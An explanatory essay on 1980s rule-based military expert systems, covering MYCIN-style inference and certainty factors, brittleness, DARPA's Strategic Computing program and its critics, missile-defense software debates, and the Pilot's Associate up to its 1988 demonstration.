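# Military expert systems of the 1980s and what they teach about AI decision support in command

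## How a rule-based expert system works

An expert system is a computer program that applies written rules, taken from human experts, to the facts of a case. Researchers built the first ones for chemistry in the 1960s and for medicine in the 1970s, and companies were buying them by the early 1980s. In 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Strategic Computing, a ten-year program costing about $1 billion, and promised expert systems that would advise fighter pilots, admirals and army staffs. Some of the systems worked, but the program as a whole delivered less than DARPA had promised. Armed forces now use a very different kind of AI for related work, but it raises the same question of how to tell, before lives depend on a machine adviser, whether it does what its sponsors say it does. With an expert system, people can start by reading the program, because it contains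 every step from fact to advice.

### Rules, facts and the inference engine

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the program's knowledge of its subject, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is the general-purpose code that applies those rules to a case and draws conclusions. Their example is MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers began developing in 1972 to advise physicians on bacterial infections. One of its rules, which van Melle prints in full in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, concludes that an organism is probably *Bacteroides* if it is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and gives a negative result on a standard laboratory stain. Because MYCIN's medical knowledge was in its rules (eventually about 500) rather than in the engine, a physician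 could correct one rule without anyone rewriting the program.

A rule fires when its conditions hold and the engine applies it. At the time, speed was measured in firings per second. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in "Artificial Intelligence", a chapter of their history of Strategic Computing, that the expert systems that existed when the program began had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 firings per second.

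The engine can work through the rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies the rules they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats the process. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal. Any condition in those rules that is not yet settled becomes a new goal. If the rules cannot settle it, the program prompts the user, and if the user has no answer, the engine ignores the rule. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which kept its questions relevant.

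Experts are seldom certain, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each fact and each rule: a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The arithmetic, as MIT's *Rule-Based Systems*, a set of lecture notes, lays it out, takes three steps:

- Where AND joins several conditions, the engine takes the lowest of their certainties.
- It multiplies that figure by the rule's own value to get the certainty of the conclusion.
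- If another rule has already given the same conclusion a positive certainty x, and the new rule gives it y, the combined figure is x + y(1 − x).

The new evidence raises the total part of the way from x to 1, which represents full certainty. The total is the same whichever rule is applied first, and it never exceeds 1.

### Is the ship ready?

Suppose a naval staff wants to know whether a frigate is ready to escort a convoy for ten days. An invented knowledge base for the purpose has six rules, each with its certainty in brackets:

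1. If both main engines work and fuel is above 60 percent, the ship can make the passage (0.9).
2. If the sonar passed its last test and the sonar team is at full strength, the ship can find submarines (0.8).
3. If the helicopter is aboard and fit to fly, the ship can find submarines (0.5).
4. If the ship can make the passage and can find submarines, it is ready (0.8).
5. If the ship completed an escort exercise in the last six months, it is ready (0.5).
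6. If the ship is due in dry dock before the escort ends, it is ready (−1.0, that is, certainly not).

It is certain that the engines work, the tanks are 85 percent full, the sonar passed its test, the sonar team is complete and the helicopter is aboard. Mechanics have just replaced a part in the helicopter and nobody has flown it since, so "fit to fly" gets 0.5. The ship finished an escort exercise four months ago and has no date in dry dock. Forward chaining then fires rules five times.

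| Firing | Rule | Arithmetic | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 × 0.9 | Can make the passage: 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 × 0.8 | Can find submarines: 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25; then 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 | Can find submarines: 0.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.85 (the lower of 0.90 and 0.85) × 0.8 | Ready: 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50; then 0.68 + 0.50 × 0.32 | Ready: 0.84 |

Rule 6 never fires. On an early 1980s computer, the whole run would take a tenth of a second or less, and the staff would read that the ship is ready, with a certainty of 0.84.

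Backward chaining reaches the same figure by starting from the conclusion, "ready", and finding the rules that support it, which are 4, 5 and 6. Rule 4 depends on the passage, so the program turns to rule 1 and asks about the engines. An officer who typed WHY at that point in a program like MYCIN would see rule 1, and a second WHY would bring up rule 4. If the officer could not say whether the helicopter was fit to fly, rule 3 would not contribute and the answer would fall only from 0.84 to 0.82. The number alone would not show that evidence was missing.

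The 0.84 is not a probability either. MYCIN's figure combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book. Its ranking of candidates with close scores was too rough to be taken precisely. The arithmetic also assumes that each rule adds independent evidence. A frigate that completed an escort exercise four months ago presumably had a working sonar, so rules 2 and 5 partly count the same thing twice. Even so, the method became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, later showed that networks built on ordinary probability theory overcome many of the method's limits.

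If fuel oil leaks into the frigate's fresh-water tanks overnight and leaves the crew with drinking water for one day, the ship cannot sail, but both versions of the system still output "ready, 0.84". No rule has a condition about water, so nothing fires if a clerk types the fact into the forward-chaining version, and the backward-chaining version never prompts for it. The other facts remain true, the rules are reasonable as far as they go, and the arithmetic is correct. The explanation facility is little help because it displays the rules that the engine used and has no list of what the rules leave out.

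### Brittleness

This weakness is called brittleness. A brittle system fails abruptly, often without warning, on cases outside those it was built for. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who created LISP, the language used for most such programs, traced brittleness to a lack of common sense. He argued that expert systems are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limitations. He gave the example of MYCIN, which recommended only two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before. MYCIN's rules could not refer to death or illness. On another occasion, McCarthy told the program that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and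 it accepted the answer.

A gap in a system's knowledge does not always lead to a confident mistake. When a user entered a bacterium identified only after MYCIN was finished, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". A system with no rule for a question can also report that it has no conclusion. The dangerous cases are like the frigate's, where enough rules fire to produce a high figure but the system has no term for the fact that matters.

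A seventh rule, on drinking water, would repair the readiness system for that one case. Fever among the crew or a mined channel would need more rules, and somebody has to think of them first. MYCIN's builders tried to protect it with redundancy, giving it several overlapping lines of reasoning to the same conclusion so that a few wrong or missing rules would do little harm. Redundancy helps when a laboratory result is missing, but much less when a whole concept is missing, and *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that flaws in the conceptual scheme are harder to fix.

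The harm a brittle program does depends on how people use its output. MYCIN was decision support, meaning software that informs, ranks or proposes, and leaves the decision to a person. McCarthy thought it did reasonably well if the physician had the common sense it lacked and understood its limits. A doctor would presumably know that cholera needs more than an antibiotic. An officer who knows about the water can likewise disregard the 0.84. But safety then depends on the officer, so it cannot be measured by testing the program alone.

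Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system was built as specified, from validation, which is checking that it does what its users need under the conditions of use. The frigate readiness system would pass verification, since its six rules are the ones its designers wanted and the engine applies them correctly, but it fails validation. Validation was the harder job for expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems*, a review of working projects, that the challenge usually lay more in getting the specification right than in matching the program to it.

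MYCIN shows that a system can give good advice and still be impractical to use. Outside specialists judged its recommendations as good as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, but the planned trial on the hospital wards never took place. Physicians had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in each consultation and could not volunteer the important facts at the start. The system also ran on a computer that few hospitals could afford. Its builders had assumed that physicians would adopt it once the need for it and its performance were proven, an assumption they later called naive.

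### Why the field looked ready in 1983

Expert systems had real achievements despite these weaknesses. DENDRAL, widely regarded as the first expert system, grew out of the question of how a NASA spacecraft might recognize life on Mars. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had an algorithm that listed every possible molecule for a chemical formula. Starting in 1965, Edward Feigenbaum's team at Stanford interviewed Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi and turned what they learned into rules for searching that list. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) reports that the program worked out the structure of unknown compounds from instrument readings and rivaled expert chemists for certain classes of compound. Feigenbaum drew from it what he called the knowledge principle, that a program's success depends more on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge than on clever reasoning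 methods.

MYCIN applied the principle to medicine. Roland and Shiman report that its 475 rules took 20 person-years, or about 24 rules per person per year. That overstates the work each rule required, because the same people were also inventing the explanation facility and the treatment of uncertainty. Still, the technology was supposed to reach its full potential in programs with thousands or tens of thousands of rules.

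XCON, originally called R1, showed that expert systems could be commercially useful. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It checked customers' orders for VAX computers, added missing components and drew up the layout. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and a database of about 4,000 parts, and it made so many mistakes that the project was nearly cancelled three times. Bobrow and colleagues report that after more than 50 person-years of further work, it had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. By the middle of the decade, DEC estimated that the system was saving $40 million a year. The estimate is the company's own, but DEC kept paying for the expensive upkeep. About half of the added rules corrected or refined what the system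 already did, while much of the rest dealt with new computer models.

XCON had advantages that a military adviser would lack. Orders arrived all the time, so test cases were plentiful. Missing parts revealed a bad configuration, and the mistake delayed a delivery. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to choose routine tasks that take an expert an hour or two. They warned against problems that involve complicated spatial models, complex relations of cause and time, or human intentions. Much of what happens in a battle involves such problems.

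The other limit on growth was knowledge acquisition, the work of getting expertise out of people and into rules. Textbooks leave out the messy details that practitioners take for granted, so a trained interviewer, called a knowledge engineer, had to watch experts solve real cases, write down what they seemed to be doing, and go back to them with the errors that resulted. Experts also differ from one another, as the builders of an oil-exploration system for Schlumberger discovered late in the project, when they found that the man whose knowledge they had captured worked in a very different style from a number of his peers. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness and knowledge acquisition as the constraints that the recent history of expert systems had exposed.

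### Shells and blackboards

One way to cut the labor was to reuse everything except the knowledge. In 1974 van Melle removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and added fifteen rules from a Pontiac service manual for diagnosing a faulty car horn. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, says the result supported the builders' belief that the engine was general. The engine became EMYCIN, the first expert-system shell, which is an expert system without its subject knowledge, meant to be filled in for any field. DARPA later wanted a shell general enough for all its military applications.

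Larger problems needed several kinds of expertise at once, and 1980s developers could combine them using a design called the blackboard. It came from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. Separate modules, called knowledge sources, read from a shared database, the blackboard, and write their results back to it. For the frigate, one module might assess the engines and another the weather, each posting its conclusion for the readiness rules to use. No module depends on how the others work internally, so different teams can build them independently, provided that each module uses the blackboard's format. The system is still brittle, because the blackboard will have no information about water if no module deals with it.

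Shells were also limited in the kinds of problems they could handle. EMYCIN assumed a fixed list of possible answers and a single snapshot of data, with no new reports arriving while the program ran. Those assumptions suit diagnosis, classification and judging whether a ship is ready, but not planning what to do with the ship. MYCIN's builders had faced the same difficulty when their program had to choose a combination of drugs, which meant weighing many constraints against one another. They could not put that part into ordinary rules, so they wrote it largely as specialized procedures.

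## What DARPA promised in 1983 and what its critics replied

DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing*, on 28 October 1983. The agency wanted expert systems that could plan while new reports kept arriving, a kind of work that shells such as EMYCIN handled worst. The plan describes three demonstrations. The army would get a vehicle that drove itself up to 50 kilometers across country. The air force would get the Pilot's Associate, software to advise fighter pilots in the cockpit. The navy would get a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. This system would help a commander assess a situation, compare options, issue a plan and follow its execution.

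The Pilot's Associate was supposed to take over routine chores, detect the early signs of a malfunction and pass on the tactics of more experienced pilots. Each pilot would train it to respond in particular ways, such as adjusting the controls after wing damage. The carrier system would display the battle area, rank hypotheses about what the enemy intended and propose courses of action, or candidate plans, to the commander. It would simulate the likely outcome of each plan and explain why some looked better than others. Once the commander had chosen, it would write and send the orders, then compare events with its forecast. DARPA acknowledged that no existing system directly helped anyone generate options or weigh uncertainty.

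### Kahn, Cooper and the "pull" of applications

DARPA's planners expected these applications to "pull" the rest of the technology along. If an admiral were to talk to the carrier system in English, for instance, the language software alone would need to run about a billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million. Engineers would therefore have to build machines with many processors working in parallel, and those machines would need better chips. DARPA also wanted each application to be large enough to expose the problems that appear when a laboratory program grows into a real system.

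The emphasis on using applications to pull the technology forward came late. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) traces the program to a proposal that Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wrote in September 1982. Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, mostly for chips, computer design and AI, which he thought were ready for major advances. He expected only one or two military applications to get far in that time. He wanted a broad technology base from which applications would grow later. He argued that nobody could say in advance what they would be or when they would arrive, any more than Lewis and Clark could have described what they were going to find.

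Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, liked the proposal but did not think he could sell it. He had run a NASA space center and was used to dates and measures of progress. He had also learned from members of Congress and their aides that a request for hundreds of millions of new dollars needed a clear payoff. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper used the three applications both to steer the research and to show politicians what they were paying for. In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had the plan rewritten by Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist who had joined DARPA the month before. Kahn found the result "inflammatory", but he agreed to supply the timelines Cooper wanted, provided the document named no author.

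Under the compromise, the builders of the Pilot's Associate could start from existing technology, which would not drive new research, or wait for new technology, which would make their schedule depend on breakthroughs that nobody could date. Roland and Shiman found no mechanism in the plan for coordinating work on applications with work on the technology base. The early budget followed Kahn's priorities more than Cooper's. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three fiscal years, including $159 million (54 percent) for the technology base and $48 million (16 percent) for military applications. Most of the rest was for shared equipment and services. Spending on applications would grow quickly only in the late 1980s.

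Competition from Japan made DARPA's program urgent. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with humanlike intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, whose team had built DENDRAL, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. Congress was alarmed, and a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

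Cooper and Kahn did not privately share the alarm. Both went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later told Roland and Shiman that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in conversations on Capitol Hill and had made the trip specifically to gather material for the argument. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

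### The targets

To set the plan's timelines, Kahn asked computer scientists around the country how far their fields could advance in five or ten years with enough money. He told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Most of them already worked with DARPA, which was then the largest single source of funding for American computer science, according to the abstract of Stefik's *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). They knew the technology better than anyone, but they stood to gain from an optimistic forecast.

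The plan includes a baseline, so readers can check how optimistic its targets were. The last column of the table compares each target with that baseline or, where DARPA gave the speed in instructions, with the fastest conventional computers of 1983.

| System | Rules | Speed | Increase over 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert system in 1983 | About 2,000 | 50 to 100 firings a second | – |
| Self-driving vehicle, navigation only | 6,500 | 7,000 firings a second | 3 times the rules, 70 to 140 times the speed |
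| Pilot's Associate, monitoring of basic flight systems only | Several thousand | Perhaps 100 times current speed | About 100 times the speed |
| Carrier battle group | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second | 10 times the rules, 250 to 330 times the speed |
| Expert-system technology in general, by 1993 | 30,000 | 12,000 firings per second of battle time, at up to 5 times real time | 15 times the rules, 600 to 1,200 times the speed |

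"Five times real time" means the computer would play through 100 seconds of a battle in 20. At that rate it would fire up to 60,000 rules per second of elapsed time. DARPA warned that such figures were only for comparison, since one firing could take tens of thousands of instructions and future rules would be more complex. In the plan's summary, DARPA put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, but the management chapter gives $500 million.

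Engineers at least knew how to pursue speed, by building faster chips and using more processors, although they had not yet solved how to program those processors to work together. But more speed could not supply a missing rule. Even if the frigate readiness system ran a thousand times faster, it would still output "ready, 0.84" for a ship without drinking water.

The rule counts were harder to reach because people had to write the rules. MYCIN's builders wrote about 24 rules per person per year. At that rate, the carrier system's 20,000 rules would take some 840 person-years, or more than eight years for 100 people. XCON's developers later added about 2,750 rules in somewhat more than 50 person-years, or at most 55 rules per person per year. At that rate, 20,000 rules would take at least 360 person-years. Both estimates assume that later rules take no more work than earlier ones, but they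 probably take more, since each new rule can interact with all the existing ones.

Money alone would not have ruled this out. At the program's peak, DARPA expected to pay about $150 million a year for 15 to 20 research communities of at least 100 people each, or $75,000 to $100,000 per person. At those rates, 840 person-years would cost $63 million to $84 million, which is more than the applications budget for the first three years but at most 14 percent of $600 million. Trained people were scarcer. DARPA noted a shortage of AI specialists, and experienced naval officers also had to leave their duties for months of interviews.

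Shells were meant to shorten the work by giving teams a ready-made engine, which MYCIN's builders had to invent. Teams still had to draw the knowledge out of experts, however, and DARPA itself called knowledge acquisition the most time-consuming part of building an expert system. It planned software that would take in knowledge directly from experts, texts and data. The figure of 840 person-years would have fallen sharply if that software had worked, but in 1983 the software was still a research goal.

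*Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by the Pentagon's own advisers on the Defense Science Board, endorsed DARPA's three applications as "absolutely right". But the board also saw how difficult they would be. A typical laboratory demonstration had 100 rules and a day to respond, while a life-or-death system would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. The board warned that writing the rules might cost more than everything else combined, because the writers would first have to fully understand the human behavior they wanted to reproduce.

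The board's members could not agree on how soon any of this would work, so they published their differing views in signed appendices. Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett criticized the program, though neither tried to stop it. Brooks, who had led development of IBM's best-known operating system, thought DARPA favored "the glamorous and speculative" over what could be done. He worried that it would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. Everett, who had worked on the first American computerized air-defense system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its own problems more than it needed extra computing power.

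### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA justified the effort with a story from "a recent conflict", which it did not name. One side had a computer-controlled radar meant to find and follow aircraft automatically, even if they maneuvered or dropped decoys. The other side owned the same radar and knew how it behaved. Its pilots approached in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar followed the center of the group, jittered around a point where there was no aircraft, and lost all four.

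The logical fix was simple, but the soldiers operating the radar had no way to install it. Specialists at home diagnosed the problem, recreated the situation, wrote and evaluated new software, and flew it out to the radar sites. This took several days, even as a crash program. DARPA concluded that computers with inflexible logic were of limited value when the enemy did something new. It argued that expert systems would be easier to adapt because people could read their rules and change them quickly.

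Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The group had grown out of an electronic discussion list that began at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto in October 1981, among people worried about computers and nuclear war. In a 1984 assessment of Strategic Computing, three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that expert systems would share the radar's weakness. The radar's designers had failed to anticipate a tactic. People who write a rule base also have to anticipate the situations its rules will meet, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed.

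DARPA's claim was reasonable for the second attack but wrong for the first. Soldiers had to notice the failure and work out its cause. Specialists then had to reproduce it, write a fix, check it and deliver it. Readable rules might help with the diagnosis and would certainly speed up the writing. If a soldier could type in the new rule at the radar site, nobody would have to fly it there. But the first four aircraft would still get through, because the radar loses them before anyone knows that a rule is missing. Checking would also take as long as before, unless the soldiers skipped it and trusted a new rule that nobody had tried alongside the old ones.

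The critics showed that some situations will always fall outside the rules, but not how many. A good tracking expert might have supplied a general rule, such as "if one target splits into several, follow each of them", that would have defeated this tactic and many others nobody had thought of. A system with broader knowledge fails less often, and people also fail when an enemy surprises them. Neither side had yet run tests to find out whether an expert system would fail too often to be useful.

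Some experts in the field shared the doubts that opponents of the arms race had about DARPA's promises. Bobrow and colleagues, who studied and built expert systems, wrote in 1986 that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had fed unrealistic expectations. The researchers' group also objected on moral grounds. Its members feared that the self-driving vehicle would become a robot tank, and they asked who would program its rules for opening fire. Roland and Shiman report that other computer scientists generally welcomed the program because it brought new money and took nothing from existing projects.

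### What a proof leaves out

A natural reply to the critics was that better engineering would make military software reliable. Some computer scientists hoped to go further and prove mathematically that a program was correct. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for an international physicians' organization's symposium on accidental nuclear war, examined that hope. By then researchers had proved some small operating systems and compilers correct. Compilers are the programs that translate code for the machine.

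Smith's main example was a false alarm in 1960, when the American ballistic-missile warning system reported the rising moon as a massive Soviet attack. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected a real object and the computer had processed the signals as intended, but the designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon.

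A proof of correctness would not have helped, because it shows only that a program matches its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. The specification rests on a model of the world, a simplified picture that includes missiles, aircraft and whatever else the designers considered relevant. A proof cannot show that the model matches the world, because the world is not a mathematical object. A warning system whose specification left out the moon could have been proved correct and still have raised the alarm.

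Proof is thus the strictest form of verification, but the moonrise was a failure of validation. The same distinction applies to an expert system, whose rules are its model of the world. Safety engineers later reached a similar view. Nancy Leveson, a leading researcher on software accidents, wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

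Experience can sometimes reveal what a model leaves out, even if proof cannot. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) groups the moonrise with other computer failures, including subtle ones that engineers learned about only from experience. Engineers knew about the moon after 1960, but critics of missile defense pointed out that its builders could not expect to learn in this way.

### Missile defense as the extreme case

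President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, on 23 March 1983. DARPA first told Congress about Strategic Computing three weeks later, and many people assumed that the two were the same program. Chris Hables Gray, in a 1988 paper quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, called the missile-defense battle manager "conceptually (though not administratively)" part of Strategic Computing. The programs were run separately, and Cooper, who privately doubted that missile defense would work, moved DARPA's research on it to the new missile-defense organization.

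DARPA had nevertheless used missile defense in its October plan as an extreme example of the need for machine intelligence. It wrote that the systems would have to react so fast that people would probably rely on automation almost completely, and that the situation would be very complex and unpredictable. The critics saw this combination as a reason not to build the system at all. At a hearing, two senators pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to decide anything, and he dismissed the question as hypothetical. Senator Joseph Biden replied that he did not want the program in the hands of a man like Cooper.

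The most influential technical criticism came from David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked on navy programs. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the missile-defense organization on computing and explained why in a series of short papers. He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either would look like. It would run on a network of sensors, computers and weapons, some of which the enemy would have destroyed. The battle would leave people little time to intervene and none to repair a program. Above all, nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed in a war.

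Testing mattered so much to Parnas because software becomes reliable through use and correction. An engineer who loads a bridge with 10 tons and then with 20 can be fairly sure how it will behave at 15, but a program can handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one between them. Large programs usually reach their users with serious errors, which programmers remove over several versions as complaints come in, but they would not get to release a second version of a missile-defense system.

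Parnas did not expect expert systems to help. He argued that the rules obtained by studying how people work tend to be incomplete and inconsistent, and that builders then patch them by trial and error, adding a rule whenever a case goes wrong. The resulting program is hard to understand and predict. This objection applies to any large rule base. XCON had become very accurate through much the same patching, but it had a steady supply of real orders to expose its mistakes.

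The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its answer in December 1985. It agreed that the software for a tightly centralized defense would be too complex to trust, and it criticized contractors for designing the weapons before the software. But it believed engineers could build the software if they started with a simpler overall design. Its members favored many small groups of sensors and weapons that would fight largely on their own and exchange little information. Engineers could then test one group thoroughly and infer from the results how the whole defense would perform.

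That inference is sound only if the groups fail independently. If each group has a one in ten chance of missing a warhead, and the failures are unrelated, three groups in succession will miss only one warhead in a thousand. If all of them run the same program and the enemy uses a decoy it cannot recognize, all three will miss together. The radar story is a small example, since one tactic defeated every radar of that type until new software arrived. The Eastport design would have made faults easier to find and damage easier to contain, but it offered no way to test against a decoy the enemy had kept secret.

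Other defenders pointed to large systems that worked. Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories cited the American telephone network, which was enormous, spread across a continent and very reliable. But the network had become reliable under heavy use. Millions of people made calls every day, engineers found and repaired failures, and a dropped call did little harm. Parnas had said that missile defense would lack these conditions, so the comparison did not answer his objection.

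### Advice and automatic action

Most of what DARPA proposed for commanders was decision support, so a person would decide whether to act on the program's output. Smith's argument still applies, because a carrier adviser's rules are a model of war at sea and leave things out, just as the warning system's specification left out the moon. But a person can catch the error before anyone acts on it. The officers in 1960 could do so because they had time to think, had information that the computer lacked, and had the authority to disregard its warning. A person who lacks any one of these is a much weaker safeguard.

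By this standard, DARPA's two advisory systems differed a good deal. A carrier staff planning a strike for the next morning has hours, as well as its own intelligence officers and reports from other ships. A fighter pilot may have only seconds, and much of what the pilot knows about the enemy comes through the same instruments that feed the advisory system. DARPA also intended the Pilot's Associate to act on its own in some prearranged cases, and the critics' arguments about automatic systems apply in full to those cases at least.

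Parnas's point about testing is much weaker for systems that give advice. DARPA planned to evaluate each application by the services' usual methods. Pilots would fly over instrumented combat ranges with and without the Pilot's Associate, and evaluators would compare how well they fought. That is a fair test of whether the advice helps, and nobody could run a comparable one for missile defense. A naval staff could also use a planning aid in its daily work and correct the rules as errors turned up, so Buchsbaum's telephone network is a reasonable comparison for such an aid.

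In peacetime, a system does not face an enemy who has studied it and is looking for a tactic that its designers missed. Exercises help to the extent that the officers playing the enemy are free to be inventive. Even good test results would have been hard to rely on, because DARPA's 1983 plan called for the carrier system to modify its own rules after every phase of an engagement, based on what had happened, so by the second day of a battle the staff would have been taking advice from rules that nobody had tested.

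## The Pilot's Associate and its helicopter successor

DARPA's 1983 plan described the Pilot's Associate only vaguely, so the agency paid Perceptronics, a research company, and several other firms to work out what it should contain. They settled on five cooperating expert systems. Scientists and engineers at the Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Ohio then did most of the planning, with advice from experienced flight crews and AI researchers. Roland and Shiman quote an Air Force scientist who remembered the statement of work as "almost philosophical", with no detailed specifications. This gave the builders room to experiment but made the finished system hard to verify, because there were few requirements to check it against.

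In February 1986, two teams won contracts to build the Pilot's Associate. Lockheed-Georgia, leading a team of eight companies and universities, received $13.2 million for an air-to-air combat version. McDonnell Aircraft, leading a team of three companies, received $8.8 million for a version to help pilots attack ground targets. Each company paid half the cost of its work, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the Air Force's next fighter, the Advanced Tactical Fighter. McDonnell's team did badly at the main demonstration in 1988 and lost its contract in 1990, after what an Air Force participant called "almost five years of failure interrupted by intermittent success". Almost all the evidence on how the Pilot's Associate performed therefore comes from Lockheed's version.

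### Five expert systems and one pilot

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) divides the system into two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface. Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Carl Lizza was its program manager. Of the two assessors, situation assessment tracked the world outside the aircraft and system status monitored the aircraft itself. The tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and the mission planner revised the flight plan when a threat disrupted it. The interface connected these four modules to the pilot.

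Suppose a fuel valve sticks just as an enemy fighter appears. Situation assessment identifies the fighter and estimates whether it can attack, while system status calculates how much fuel the pilot can still use. Using these reports, the tactics planner proposes an evasive turn and the mission planner proposes a shorter route home. The interface displays both. If the pilot accepts one, it becomes an active plan, and the interface shows the information needed to carry it out.

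Rouse and Hammer, who worked for the company that built the interface's knowledge bases, Search Technology, explain in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* how the interface chose what to display. Some displays came from small programs called message experts that each handled one kind of event, such as an engine compressor stall. These programs were rarely longer than fifty lines, so engineers could correct them easily. Other displays depended on the active plan. A landing plan, for example, called for the airport's radio frequencies and a map of the airport. Errors in these displays were harder to trace, because the system might have chosen the wrong plan or attached the wrong information to the right one.

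Getting consistent advice from the five systems was also difficult. The Good Science Project reports that each had its own objective and that the pilot sometimes received conflicting recommendations. For instance, a hard turn at full power may be the best way to evade a missile even when it is the worst thing for a damaged engine. Conflicting recommendations can each follow from sound rules, so correcting the rules one at a time would not remove the conflict.

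Lockheed had nearly overlooked the job of combining the systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (2013), its technical lead, David S., recalls the meeting where the company planned its proposal. Each group of specialists explained what it could contribute. When someone asked who would integrate the work, nobody spoke until David S. suggested that Lockheed, as the prime contractor, should do it.

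### The plan-goal graph

Lockheed's team dealt with the conflicting advice by trying to infer what the pilot was doing. It built a plan-goal graph, a network that links a pilot's actions to the plans they might belong to, and those plans to the goals they serve. Each link has a rule for when the connection makes sense. Further links prevent incompatible plans from being active together, and others connect each plan to the information a pilot needs for it.

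Rouse and Hammer illustrate the method with an aircraft's landing gear. In their graph, raising the gear has four possible explanations. Suppose a pilot is approaching a runway and lowers the gear for the first time, but only two of the three wheels lock. The pilot then raises the gear while continuing to descend. The system compares the explanations with the facts:

| Possible plan | When it would explain the action | Does it fit? |
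|---|---|---|
| Climb | The aircraft has just taken off | No, it is approaching a runway |
| Go-around | The pilot has abandoned the landing and is climbing away | No, it is still descending |
| Gear-up landing | At most one wheel works, even after several attempts | No, two have locked on the first attempt |
| Gear cycle | The gear has not locked, so the pilot retracts it to try again | Yes |

The search continues up the graph from the gear-cycle plan until it reaches a plan or goal that is already active, in this case landing. This explains the action, so the interface can keep the landing displays on screen. A simpler program might warn the pilot, who is busy with a fault, not to land with the wheels up.

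The same inference helps with conflicting advice. If the graph shows that the pilot is evading a missile, the system can prioritize advice that helps with the evasion. But the damaged engine may still fail, so the designers also have to decide which warnings are serious enough to interrupt the pilot.

The rules had to describe what the pilot was doing, which could differ from what the pilot ought to do. Rouse and Hammer give the example of a landing with limited engine thrust. A rule for recognizing this landing should look at how much thrust the pilot is using. An engine fault is the usual reason for such a landing, but a rule that looked for a fault would miss a pilot practicing the maneuver with healthy engines.

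Some actions remain ambiguous for a few seconds. When the pilot lowers the gear a second time, the action is part of a normal landing if the wheels lock and part of another gear cycle if they do not. The interface has to choose its displays before the wheels either lock or fail to lock.

### The demonstrations of 1988 to 1992

Lockheed demonstrated its system on a simulated mission in March 1988. The system identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But the Good Science Project reports that the system took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so observers could judge whether the advice was good but not whether a pilot could have used it in time. At that rate, advice that should take 5 seconds would take 30, too late if a missile is 20 seconds away.

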